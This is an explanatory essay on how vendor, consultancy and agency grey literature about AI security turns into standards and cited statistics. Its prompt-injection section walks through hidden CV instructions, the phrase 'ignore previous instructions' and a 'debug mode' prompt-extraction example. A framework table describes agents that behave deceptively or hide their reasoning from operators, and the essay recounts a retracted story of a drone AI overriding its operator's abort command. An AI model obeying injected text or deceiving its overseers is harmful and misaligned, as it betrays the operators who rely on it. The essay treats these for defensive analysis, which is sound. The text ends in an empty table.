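# How vendor and consultancy grey literature shapes AI security norms and standards

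## What grey literature is and how advice becomes a rule

Companies that sell security products, cloud services or consulting write much of the published advice on securing AI systems, and some of that advice later appears in government guidance, technical standards and contracts. Databricks, which sells a platform for storing data and building AI, published a white paper on AI security risks and controls, which are measures for reducing those risks, such as limiting what an AI agent may access. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites the white paper and refers readers to its controls by number. A hospital or bank that buys AI software may later copy the finished guidance into its contracts, and its suppliers would then have to comply.

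Nobody along that chain has to test whether the controls reduce harm, though someone may well have done so.

### Grey literature and its kinds

Librarians call documents like the Databricks white paper grey literature. Schöpfel (2011), in *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature*, traces the idea to a 1975 book on technical reports by Charles Auger, who did not use the term until the 1989 edition. Conferences in Luxembourg (1997) and New York (2004) settled on an economic definition, under which a document is grey if no commercial publisher controls it and publishing is not the main business of the body that produced it. Schöpfel found this too broad once the web arrived, because it covers almost everything online. The Prague definition, which Schöpfel proposed in 2010, keeps the economic test and adds that the item must be a document, be protected by intellectual property rights,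 and be good enough for a library or repository to want to collect and keep.

The quality condition fits AI security awkwardly. A library might keep a long white paper but probably not a company blog post, yet Megas and colleagues cite blog posts from Google and from XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. The working definition in this field is looser and covers documents that companies, agencies or associations issue outside academic publishing and its peer review. It includes NIST's own drafts and the lists that volunteer groups publish. This definition depends on how a document is published, regardless of who stands to gain from it.

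A vendor is a company that sells a product or service related to what its document recommends. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI count as vendors because they publish safety claims about models they sell. A consultancy sells advice, audits or staff, and gains when others adopt a framework it knows well. Vendor staff also write ordinary academic papers. Megas and colleagues, for example, cite a conference paper on how real attackers behave, written by people from Meta, Norton, the security company Robust Intelligence and two universities. A reader therefore needs to know separately whether the author has an interest and whether anyone reviewed the document.

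Most of the grey literature on AI security belongs to one of five kinds:

- A framework is an organised list of risks, controls or practices, with no binding force of its own. The Databricks white paper is one.
- A threat report describes attacks that the issuer has seen, often on its own customers or through its own product. Megas and colleagues cite two from AI developers: Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign that attackers ran with AI, and an OpenAI report on malicious uses of its models.
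- A survey asks security managers or other staff what has happened to them, what they fear and sometimes what they plan to buy. The answers depend heavily on whom the company asked and how it worded the questions.
- A product test measures how well a tool finds or blocks attacks. The vendor may run it, or a customer, or an outside laboratory.
- An analyst report comes from a research firm that compares vendors or forecasts a market. Buyers pay for these reports, and often the vendors under comparison are clients as well.

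In practice, the kinds of grey literature overlap. A threat report can end with a list of recommended controls, including some that the issuer sells.

Even documents of the same kind can serve different purposes. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, compares three well-known catalogues of attacks on AI. NIST's taxonomy draws on more than 400 references but files some attacks under several headings. For example, model poisoning, which means tampering with the model itself, has three separate identifiers. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and methods and links them to documented cases. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security specialists, covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of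 AI behind chatbots. Kiribuchi and colleagues find it clear and practical for developers, but with limited insight into what attackers can do or how the attacks work technically.

### From framework to requirement

Advice gains force in steps. A framework binds nobody. A standard is a document that a recognised standards body has formally adopted. A requirement is a duty that a law, contract or certification scheme imposes, and breaching it has consequences, such as a fine or a lost sale. The wording can stay the same at each step, but the consequences for a company that ignores it change.

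| Body | What it mostly issues | What it can and cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Frameworks | Compels nobody; buyers and auditors may choose to adopt its lists |
| Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | Frameworks | Sets the terms of its own assurance programme; cannot make a company join |
| MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government | Frameworks | Compels nobody |
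| NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce | Frameworks and some standards | Cannot bind private companies; US law and policy bind federal agencies to some of its publications |
| ETSI, a European standards body with roots in telecommunications | Standards and technical specifications | Cannot make companies use them; EU law can give some of them legal weight |
| CEN-CENELEC, two European bodies made up of national standards organisations | Standards | Obliges its national members to adopt its European standards; cannot oblige companies |
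| ISO, the International Organization for Standardization | Standards | Compels nobody and certifies nobody |

The rungs are less separate than they look in the table, because people work on more than one. The NIST draft has nine authors, two from NIST's own cybersecurity division and seven from MITRE.

None of these bodies can fine a company or cancel its contract. Legislators, regulators, buyers and certifiers do that, usually by citing a document that somebody else wrote. ISO is the clearest case, since ISO (2019) describes its standards as voluntary and free of contractual, legal or statutory requirements. ISO leaves certification to independent bodies, but acknowledges that for some industries a certificate is a legal or contractual requirement. *ISO*, a page by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), describes two ways its standards become requirements. Some countries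 have written ISO standards into their regulations, mainly standards on health, safety or the environment. The ISO 9000 standards on quality management became a market requirement through pressure from customers.

Advice can also become a rule without going through a standards body. OWASP has published a Top 10 list of web application risks since 2003, long before its list for language models. It calls the web list "primarily an awareness document" but concedes that organisations have used it as a de facto standard from the start. The 2007 edition's author told Pivot Point Security (2020), a consultancy, that a notice at the front read "This is not a standard; please don't use it as such". Companies used it as one anyway. Some of the risks on the list are hard to test for. Most forms of testing cannot detect "insecure design", for example, so nobody can fully check compliance with the whole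 list, even when a contract demands it. OWASP also discourages tool vendors from claiming full coverage of the Top 10 because, it says, such claims are untrue.

Voluntary guidance can also gain force without a contract. After a breach, a regulator may ask whether the company had followed the best-known guidance. KPMG (2026) told clients that the NIST draft, though voluntary, "may potentially serve as a benchmark for regulators". KPMG sells help with such benchmarks, so it has a reason to play up their importance, but the history of ISO 9000 and the OWASP list makes the prediction plausible.

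A document can have "requirements" in its title without being binding. A company that ignores ETSI's technical specification TS 104 223, "Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems", breaches nothing unless a law, contract or certificate refers to it.

### Prompt injection and guardrails

Much of this advice concerns the risk that a language model will follow instructions planted in the text it is given to process. Suppose a recruiter uses a program built on an LLM to sort job applications. The program sends the model a single block of text containing an instruction to score the CV against the job requirements, followed by the CV itself. One applicant has added a line to the CV, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model processes that line with the rest of the text and may follow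 it.

This is prompt injection, which is text or other input that makes an AI model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The CV is an indirect case because the applicant never touches the recruiter's system, whereas in a direct case the attacker types into the chatbot. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a message telling the model that it is now in debug mode and should reveal its hidden rules.

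In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C uses the CV to explain why prompt injection is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which fixes in advance which part is data, so the database engine never runs that part as a command. A language model has no built-in division between commands and data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and it processes the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV in the same way. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to favour the operator's instructions or by marking the CV as data, but David C doubts that anything will remove the risk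 completely.

A guardrail is a filter or rule that developers place around a model to block harmful inputs or outputs. The recruiter's supplier could add one that rejects any CV containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions". It would catch the applicant above but miss one who wrote that the earlier criteria do not apply to this candidate, and the possible rewordings are endless. David C therefore distrusts lists of forbidden phrases and puts more weight on limiting what the system can do after an attack succeeds. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. For the recruiter, this could mean letting the model suggest a score but not send invitations. David C also warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

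### Four meanings of "validated"

A vendor who calls a framework or a guardrail "validated" could be answering any of four questions, and the answers need very different evidence.

One working demonstration is enough to show that a risk exists. For example, if a hidden line in a CV gets a weak candidate approved, prompt injection is a real risk.

The demonstration doesn't show how common the attack is. Measuring that requires a count of attacks and a count of the systems that attackers could have hit. A company that sees only its own customers may have these counts for them but for no one else.

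To test whether the control works, someone sends attacks at the guardrail and counts how many get through. The result depends heavily on which attacks are used. If they come from a fixed list of known phrases, a filter built from the same list will look excellent. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and keeps adjusting until something passes, which is closer to what a determined applicant would do.

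To judge whether the control reduces harm in use, the recruiter would want to know whether fewer manipulated applications reach the interview stage once the guardrail is running, and how many honest applicants it rejects. This evidence is the hardest to get because attackers change their methods over time, and firms that buy more security tend to differ from other firms in ways that also affect how often they are breached.

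Strictly, validation is evidence that following the advice reduces harm. Only evidence from actual use fully provides this, though a good adaptive test is a partial substitute. Expert agreement is a different kind of evidence. OWASP's contributors chose the entries for their LLM list through rounds of voting. Such a vote is decent evidence that experienced people take a risk seriously, but much weaker evidence that the remedies listed with it will work.

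The history of SQL injection is a rough example of an answer about use. David C writes that the attacks peaked around 2010, that years of breaches then led to better defaults, and that SQL injection is now rare on websites. This historical sketch describes what happened to real sites, but it has no comparison group, and other things about the web changed in the same years.

### The case for grey literature

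Auger's 1975 book credited reports with greater speed and flexibility than other channels, and with room for detail. Prompt injection shows this speed. For the term's origin in 2022, David C links to a post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog and a page by Preamble, an AI security company, neither of which is an academic publication. Official guidance moves far more slowly. NIST issued a concept paper for its AI profile in February 2025 and the draft that December. After further working sessions in April and May 2026, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the work as "Reviewing Comments". (An executive order of September 2026 told agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.) A developer who had to ship a product in 2023 could not wait for NIST's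 profile.

Companies also hold data that academics lack. When Anthropic or OpenAI describes how attackers misused its models, the evidence comes from the company's own systems, which outside researchers normally cannot inspect. The company may leave out embarrassing details, but without its report the public would often have no account of the attack.

Academic research left a gap. Kiribuchi and colleagues found that several of the main academic surveys of attacks on AI dealt mostly with predictive systems, which classify or forecast, and that surveys of language models came later. They add that these surveys were meant for AI researchers rather than for the people who run systems. OWASP likewise says it started its LLM list because businesses were adopting the models quickly and developers had only scattered resources on the risks.

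Grey literature is often reviewed. Deni Seymour, whom Schöpfel quotes, said in 2010 that it was a misconception that grey literature lacks peer review, since reports often pass through several levels of internal and agency review. Schöpfel's surveys in France and Belgium found that up to 60% of items had gone through some kind of quality control. It is doubtful how far this applies to vendor white papers, since the grey literature that librarians study includes theses and conference papers, which have examiners and committees. A company's internal review may be strict about technical errors but still allow a flattering choice of examples.

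A claim can be true even when the company making it has a commercial interest in it. Preamble had an interest in persuading people that prompt injection was a serious problem, and it was right. OWASP now ranks prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications, and the NCSC treats it as a weakness that may never go away. Commercial interest probably affects what companies write about more than whether their claims are true. A firm that sells input filters has good reason to publish research on attacks that filters catch, but little reason to tell the recruiter that removing the model's ability to send invitations might do more good and cost nothing.

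## How vendors and consultancies write AI security frameworks

Vendors tend to assemble their AI security frameworks from existing documents. They collect risks from papers, blog posts and earlier frameworks, then attach controls to each risk. They map the controls to well-known standards, and often to their own products, and release the finished document for free.

### The Databricks framework, step by step

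Databricks (2025) explains much of this process in the second version of its AI Security Framework, released that February. Its staff reviewed earlier frameworks, white papers, policies and laws, and worked through the risks with outside experts. They divided an AI system into 12 components, from raw data to the underlying platform, and listed 62 risks across them.

The outside contributors included security staff at Barclays, JPMorgan Chase and other banks, who know what such a document has to do in practice. Others came from HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence, which all sell AI security tools. Two executives from HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, also contributed, and the framework lists HITRUST's draft AI certification under further reading. Databricks' own contributors included a product marketing manager.

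Each risk comes with a list of controls in order of priority, from perimeter security inwards to the data. This is a common way to plan defences, but the order doesn't reflect how much each control reduces the risk.

In Control 64, Databricks tells companies to give AI models and agents (models that can act through software tools) only the access they need, much as David C advises for Britain's NCSC. It then explains the idea in terms of Unity Catalog, its own tool for managing access to data, and links to the product's instructions. Databricks openly says that "we mostly did this work for our customers", though it adds that the controls apply on any platform. The links help customers apply the principle in the product's settings.

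An accompanying spreadsheet maps the risks and controls to ten outside standards and frameworks, which saves work for compliance officers who have to meet several of them. However, a mapping shows only that two documents cover the same subject, so matching a control to an ISO standard is not evidence that the control works.

Databricks writes that its experience shows the guidelines help customers build more secure systems. It doesn't say how many customers they helped, or how those customers compared with ones who ignored the guidelines.

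Some of the advice needs little testing. Databricks (2026), which extends the framework to AI agents, describes a company agent that can query both sales figures and restricted personnel data. An employee who is not allowed to see pay data asks how executive pay affects profit margins, and the agent looks up the pay data and summarizes it. If the agent had only the employee's permissions, the personnel tool would return nothing. This follows from how permissions work, provided the company sets them correctly. Databricks also lists guardrails for this case, but the argument for them is much weaker. The question looks like ordinary business, so only a test could show whether a guardrail would catch it.

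### Cisco, MAESTRO, Google and Gartner

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover AI security and harmful content in one scheme. All five authors work for Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products. They sort attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. For harmful content, they merged categories from research, public datasets, standards and existing guardrail products into 25 types, weighing how severe each harm was and how feasible it was to detect. Considering detectability makes sense for someone building a filter. It also makes harms that no filter can detect less likely to reach the list, even though they may matter just as much.

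The totals are a poor measure of coverage, because a list can be long just from dividing the subject finely. Those 25 content types also count as subtechniques, so the 112 include "profanity" and "animal abuse" alongside ways of breaking into a system.

Chang and colleagues also compare their framework with MITRE's ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and the guidelines of AI developers on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework gets a "Yes" on all seven, while the other four get three "Yes" grades in total, out of a possible 28. Chang and colleagues assigned the grades themselves, and several of the dimensions are design goals of their own framework.

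One of their complaints about ATLAS is that it relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. A team planning the security of a new product might agree, but for anyone trying to work out which threats are real, this reliance is ATLAS's main strength.

The first release of Cisco's framework does not yet match controls to attacks comprehensively, so it offers less advice than the Databricks document, and less advice whose effectiveness anyone could test.

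MAESTRO, a framework for AI agents, began as a February 2025 blog post on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025). Ken Huang is chief executive of DistributedApps.ai and co-chairs the alliance's working groups on AI safety. In the post, Huang compares six older methods of threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) and finds that all of them miss problems specific to AI. Huang then lists threats at each layer of a seven-layer architecture, also of Huang's design. The top layer, where agents meet users and each other, has 13 threats, from impersonating an agent to manipulating its price.

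Most of these threats are deduced from the architecture. For example, if agents are listed in a registry, someone could tamper with it. This is a reasonable way to look for risks, but it can't show which ones occur in practice. The post still gained standing quickly. By December 2025, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to attacks on agents, was calling MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of one of the older methods and pointing practitioners to it. OWASP did not use MAESTRO for the guide, partly because formal methods can put newcomers off. The alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls rather than threats.

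Google, which sells cloud services and AI models, published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. It covers risks such as data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. Google later contributed SAIF material to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group it had helped found. Chang and colleagues point out that AI developers often tailor their guidelines to particular products and keep much of the underlying method private, which limits independent checks. A coalition can make guidelines less product-specific because other companies can edit the text. However, many of those companies are also vendors, and shared editing does not by itself provide a way to test the guidelines.

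The analyst firm Gartner has a framework called AI TRiSM (trust, risk and security management). Chang and colleagues' vendor framework cites an academic review that applies TRiSM to groups of AI agents, so Gartner's term reached the vendor framework through a research paper. Databricks' 2025 white paper repeats a Gartner report's prediction that by 2027 a regulator will have banned at least one global company's AI deployment. Gartner normally reserves its full reports for paying clients, so most readers of the free white paper cannot check the reasoning behind the prediction.

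### Copied risks and apparent agreement

The 2026 extension adds what Databricks calls "35 new technical security risks". The first 15 match OWASP's list of threats to agents in name and order, often nearly word for word. OWASP published that list a year earlier, on 17 February 2025, under a licence that allows copying with credit. Databricks thanks OWASP, MITRE, NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance for inspiring its research, but its table of risks does not mark which entries came from OWASP, so a reader could easily take them for Databricks' own findings.

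Databricks did replace the remedies. Three of the 15 entries show the effect:

| Risk | OWASP, December 2025 | Databricks, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Attackers plant false data in an agent's memory. Remedies: check what enters memory, isolate sessions, keep snapshots for rollback | Identical description. 17 controls, from single sign-on to secure storage of the agent's state |
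| Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | Agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". Remedies include training models to refuse, human confirmation of risky actions and tests for deception | An input triggers the harmful behaviour, and the agent may hide its reasoning from operators. 21 controls, starting with single sign-on |
| Overwhelming the human in the loop | Attackers exploit the limits of human reviewers. Remedies: automate low-risk decisions and save human attention for high-risk ones | Same threat, with approval fatigue as an example. Five controls, including rate limits and human feedback |

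The middle row matters most for alignment. OWASP describes an agent that goes wrong with no attacker involved, which is the problem alignment researchers worry about. In the Databricks entry, an input triggers the behaviour, so it looks more like an ordinary attack, and the controls reflect that. Single sign-on, for example, limits who can use an agent but doesn't stop the agent from deceiving those users. Some controls further down the list, such as evaluating the model and tracing its actions, could help with that.

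Nine of the 15 entries open with the same seven controls, mostly on logins, network access and permissions. These are sensible measures for almost any software, but the repetition suggests that Databricks attached a standard set instead of asking what would work against each threat. More strangely, the last row lists human feedback as a remedy for overloaded human reviewers.

*Threat Taxonomy*, part of a playbook for using MAESTRO, includes the same 15 threats and extends the list to 47. OWASP drew on work by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and vendors such as Precize. *SAFE-AI Full Report* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) presents a MITRE framework for selecting controls, based on NIST standards and MITRE's own ATLAS. Databricks maps its controls to NIST's publications, and NIST's draft profile cites Databricks.

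Someone who looks up memory poisoning will therefore find it in at least three frameworks and may conclude that three groups of experts identified it independently. Suppose an expert group is twice as likely to list a threat that is serious as one that isn't. If three groups list a threat independently, the odds that it is serious rise by a factor of eight (2 × 2 × 2), but they only double if two of the groups copied the first without checking. The actual increase is probably somewhere in between, since people who reuse a list usually know the field and might drop an entry they found implausible.

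Errors spread the same way. OWASP's guide includes, among its examples of deceptive behaviour, a military simulation in which an AI drone "reportedly" treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle, with lethal results. Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force colonel who told the story, corrected it in June 2023. It was a thought experiment, and the air force had never run the simulation. The example was still in the guide two and a half years later, under a licence that permits others to copy it.

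### Preprints and machine-written notes

Cisco's framework looks like an academic paper, with an abstract, keywords and 29 references, and Cisco posted it on arXiv, a free online archive of research papers. ArXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and broadly scholarly in form, but they do not send it to independent experts for peer review, as a journal would. Authors can post a paper before, after or without peer review, so its presence on arXiv does not show whether it has been reviewed.

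The Cisco report uses some of its codes inconsistently, a mistake that a careful reviewer would probably have caught. OB-005 means "System Manipulation" in the main text but "Persistence" in the appendix, and OB-002 is data theft in one place and jailbreaking in the other. This matters more than it would in most papers because the report offers these codes as a common language for describing incidents. Two companies that relied on different pages would report different attacks under the same code.

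In a white paper, a citation to a preprint looks much like a citation to a reviewed paper, and few readers follow the references to find out which it is. A preprint can still be excellent, and peer review has its own failures.

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes research notes that it produces with the help of AI, and it discloses in them that they have not passed its official review. A consultant who cites one will credit the "Cloud Security Alliance" and leave out the warning, so the next reader will see the name of a respected association and not know that its reviewers never approved the text.

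When a report took weeks to write, readers could take its existence as a sign that somebody thought the subject worth the trouble. That sign is weaker now that an AI model can summarise the existing frameworks in minutes. If asked for the main threats to AI agents, the model would find OWASP's 15 in several places and could report them as a consensus. If another framework then cites that summary, the list gains another source without any new observation behind it. The summary may be accurate, and may be more useful to a busy reader than the originals, but it should not count as further evidence.

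### Audits of the frameworks themselves

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) assessed the quality of three frameworks that organisations use as security guidance by examining them line by line. The three were NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (Britain's data protection regulator) and the European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The method came from an earlier audit by Stevens and colleagues, who found 148 issues in three digital compliance standards.

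The researchers logged a concern wherever following a recommendation as written could weaken security. They worked separately at first, then compared notes and dropped any concern they could not agree on. Four industry experts checked the results. The researchers rated each of the 136 remaining concerns from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for severity, and combined the two ratings into a risk score. To find the causes, they calculated what share of a framework's total score came from each kind of flaw. Under-defined processes accounted for about a third of ALTAI's score.

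The study reports that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the British toolkit remain unresolved. The 69.23% is a share of the concerns the auditors listed, not of all the security risks an AI system faces. Judgements of likelihood and severity are also too imprecise to justify two decimal places.

The auditors agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Another trained team would probably find many of the same flaws in the text. The study can't show that the flaws lead to breaches, because it did not follow any organisation that used the frameworks. Three of its four categories of flaw concern drafting: controls that nobody could enforce as written, processes without enough detail, and ambiguous wording. The study is therefore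 good evidence that these frameworks are vague but much weaker evidence of how much harm the vagueness does.

Like Cisco's report, it is a preprint labelled "work in progress". The paper concedes that the British toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards, and says that its target is how organisations rely on them. No vendor framework was among the three, although the method would suit one.

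A more direct test would check a framework against incidents that happened after it came out. For each incident, investigators could ask whether the framework listed the attack and whether its recommended controls would have stopped it. OWASP's (2025) announcement of its Top 10 for agents does part of this by linking entries to real cases such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. But OWASP already knew about these cases when it wrote the list, so they show that the risks exist without testing the remedies.

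### What the authors say they are offering

Framework authors can fairly answer that they never promised much of what these critics ask for. Chang and colleagues describe their framework as a conceptual map that gives teams a shared language. Databricks says its document lets security engineers and data scientists have structured conversations without learning each other's jobs. In the introduction to its spreadsheet, Databricks calls the material educational, warns that it may contain errors and says adopting a control does not guarantee compliance with any regulation.

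This is a good answer for a pure list of threats, just as we don't expect a library to prove that its classification scheme reduces ignorance. But a shared language can still fail if people apply it inconsistently. Researchers could easily test for this by having several analysts classify the same incidents separately and measuring how often they chose the same code, much as the auditors above measured their own agreement. Chang and colleagues report no such test.

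The answer is weaker when a framework recommends controls. Databricks tells readers of the 2026 extension that they can apply its guidelines to move from experiments to "robust, production-grade Agentic systems with confidence". This claim about results needs evidence, which a disclaimer in a separate spreadsheet does not provide.

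## How survey figures turn into accepted facts

Security vendors often back their advice with a number, such as the share of firms that have been breached or the total that victims have lost. Many of these numbers come from surveys. The vendor puts the most striking result in a press release, other vendors and journalists repeat it, and officials may then cite it as the size of the problem. Along the way, people tend to leave out the sample size, the exact question, the year and who paid for the survey.

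### One answer, multiplied by 200,000

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why estimates of money lost to cybercrime are especially unreliable. Florêncio and Herley both worked for Microsoft, itself a vendor, but their argument casts doubt on figures that help to sell security products.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people in a country of 200 million how much they lost last year. To estimate the national total, the researchers multiply the average answer by 200 million, which is the same as adding up all the answers and multiplying by 200,000:

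total = (200,000,000 ÷ 1,000) × sum of the answers

Each dollar of loss that a respondent reports adds $200,000 to the estimate. One person who claims to have lost $7,500 to phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) adds $1.5 billion, and usually nobody checks the claim. Five people who claim $50,000 each add $50 billion.

Pollsters scale up votes in the same way, but each person has only one vote, so someone who lies to a poll of 1,000 people moves a candidate's share by a tenth of a percentage point. A person answering a survey about losses can report any amount, so there is no limit to how far one false answer can move the estimate.

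Errors in reported losses don't cancel out. A victim who lost $500 and reports nothing lowers the total by $500, which is the most they can lower it because the lowest possible answer is zero. If the same victim instead types two extra zeros, the total rises by $49,500, and 99 other victims would each have to leave out a $500 loss to offset it.

Even when respondents answer accurately, survey estimates of losses can still be unreliable, because a few victims lose far more than the rest. In a 2007 phishing survey by Gartner, the median loss was $200 but the mean was $857. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for very unequal quantities such as wealth, these figures imply that 1% of victims suffered 59% of the losses. Gartner's survey the year before reached about 4,000 people, and roughly 128 of them said they were victims, so the top 1% of victims was about one person.

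The US Federal Trade Commission excluded two of the 4,917 responses to its 2006 survey of identity theft, one because it didn't describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Keeping them would have raised estimated losses from $15.6 billion to $52.9 billion, close to the agency's estimates for 2004 ($47 billion) and 2008 ($54 billion). The apparent drop in 2006 may therefore have come from excluding those two responses.

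Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed" in the findings of such surveys. They advised readers to ignore any loss estimate that lacks a description of the method or gives a mean without a median. Their colleague Adam Shostack had co-written a book that called security surveys too flawed to use as evidence, but he argued for "a small exception" in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

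### McAfee's trillion dollars

The best-known estimate of this kind came from McAfee, which sold anti-virus software. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) traced its history for ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation. In 2008 McAfee put Sal Viveros, a public relations official, in charge of a report on data theft. A marketing company surveyed about 1,000 executives around the world, and researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped write the report. It came out in January 2009 and estimated that companies lost an average of $4.6 million worth of intellectual property each, but it gave no worldwide total.

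McAfee added a total in the press release, which put losses by companies worldwide at more than $1 trillion. Viveros told ProPublica that people had kept asking for a total, so a group of technology, marketing and sales officials at McAfee multiplied the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. McAfee did not publicly explain the method when it announced the number.

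Dividing $1 trillion by $4.6 million gives about 217,000 companies, so each executive who answered represented more than 200 of them. An executive who overstated a loss by $10 million would have added about $2 billion to the total. Losses were easy to overstate because stolen intellectual property has no obvious price. A company whose blueprint is copied still has the blueprint, and the thief may never profit from it.

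Jackie Rees Ulmer, one of the Purdue researchers, saw a draft of the press release a few days before the launch and raised concerns. She "almost certainly" told McAfee the number was unsupportable, though Viveros said Purdue never did. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor whom McAfee listed as a contributor, heard about the number only after the announcement and called its intellectual quality "below abysmal".

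By then the estimate had reached the White House. In May 2009 the government's Cyberspace Policy Review cited it, with a footnote to the press release, and President Obama used it in a speech. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, had trusted it because it seemed to come from Purdue, but the university's researchers had not made the calculation and did not believe it.

General Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency, was still citing the trillion-dollar figure in July 2012 while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity law. The main sponsors of the Senate bill also cited it. Their bill would have created voluntary security standards for critical infrastructure, so a vendor's extrapolation had become part of the case for new standards.

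Alexander also credited Symantec, a rival of McAfee, with an estimate that American companies lose $250 billion a year to intellectual property theft. Maass and Rajagopalan tried to trace the figure. Symantec's footnote led to a legal paper that didn't contain it. The reference Symantec had meant to cite led to a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI, but the FBI said it had not developed the figure and pointed to a document that cited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a Chamber of Commerce paper, which cited the FBI.

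In 2013 McAfee paid for a new study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Two articles that used it to correct McAfee's 2009 estimate of $1 trillion misreported the earlier work. The Verge Today's *Cybercrime said to cost US $140 billion, radically less than previous estimates* gives the new range as $20 billion to $140 billion and compares this with an earlier $1 trillion for the US economy. McAfee's figure was for companies worldwide, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated* wrongly credits the 2009 study to the think tank.

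### The withdrawn ransomware paper

A more recent statistic spread in much the same way, though it came from counting attacks rather than asking victims. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, working paper, 10 April 2025) reported that groups using AI carried out 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the four authors were at MIT's Sloan business school. The other two worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, and one of them had co-founded it.

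The numerator was 2,272 attacks. The authors labelled eight groups as AI-enabled and counted every attack by those groups in 2024, whether or not the attack involved AI. The evidence for the label was weak. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the table cited a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

The denominator is also wrong. The paper gives 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware attacks, but that is exactly the sum of the attacks in 2024 that another of its tables lists for ten groups. The 80.83% is therefore eight groups' share of the attacks by those ten, not of all recorded attacks. The other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539. That table's heading describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

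The paper's executive summary is worded more strongly than its main text. The main text attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", whereas the summary describes AI as driving 80% of them. That September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

Security researchers who followed these groups disagreed. Kevin Beaumont, quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), said the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI "without any evidence". He also objected that it treated Emotet, a malware family that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. By November 2025 MIT Sloan had removed the paper and posted a note saying an update was under way. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine.

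Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. These points are reasonable, but they don't justify the 80% figure. If nobody yet had a way to measure AI's role, the paper's subtitle should not have included a measurement.

AI may still matter to attackers, especially now that they have much better models than in 2024. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) carried a similar number in October. "Linked" could mean that an AI agent ran the attack or that someone in the group once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a narrower count that is easier to interpret. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks,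 examined 405 malware samples with links to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use.

### Where the 77% comes from

One current figure about attacks on AI systems appears in two versions. Braidwood (2026) writes in *The AI security questionnaire, sentence-by-sentence for 2026* that 77% of organisations identified AI-related breaches in the past year. Companies can send the questionnaire to their AI suppliers, and Braidwood runs GLACIS, which sells assurance for AI products. AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) states that 77% of enterprises reported an AI-related security incident in 2025, and credits IBM and Teleport, a security company.

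Braidwood's version comes from a survey of 150 IT security and data science leaders by HiddenLayer, an AI security vendor that contributed to the Databricks framework. The company published the figure in a press release on 6 March 2024 (HiddenLayer, 2024), so the "past year" was roughly 2023, more than two years before Braidwood repeated the phrase in April 2026.

The wording had already started to change in 2024. HiddenLayer's own download page, *AI Threat landscape Report 2024* (2024), leaves out the time limit, and the headline of Tech.co's *Study* (2024) applies the result to businesses in general.

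| Source | Whom the 77% describes | What happened to them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
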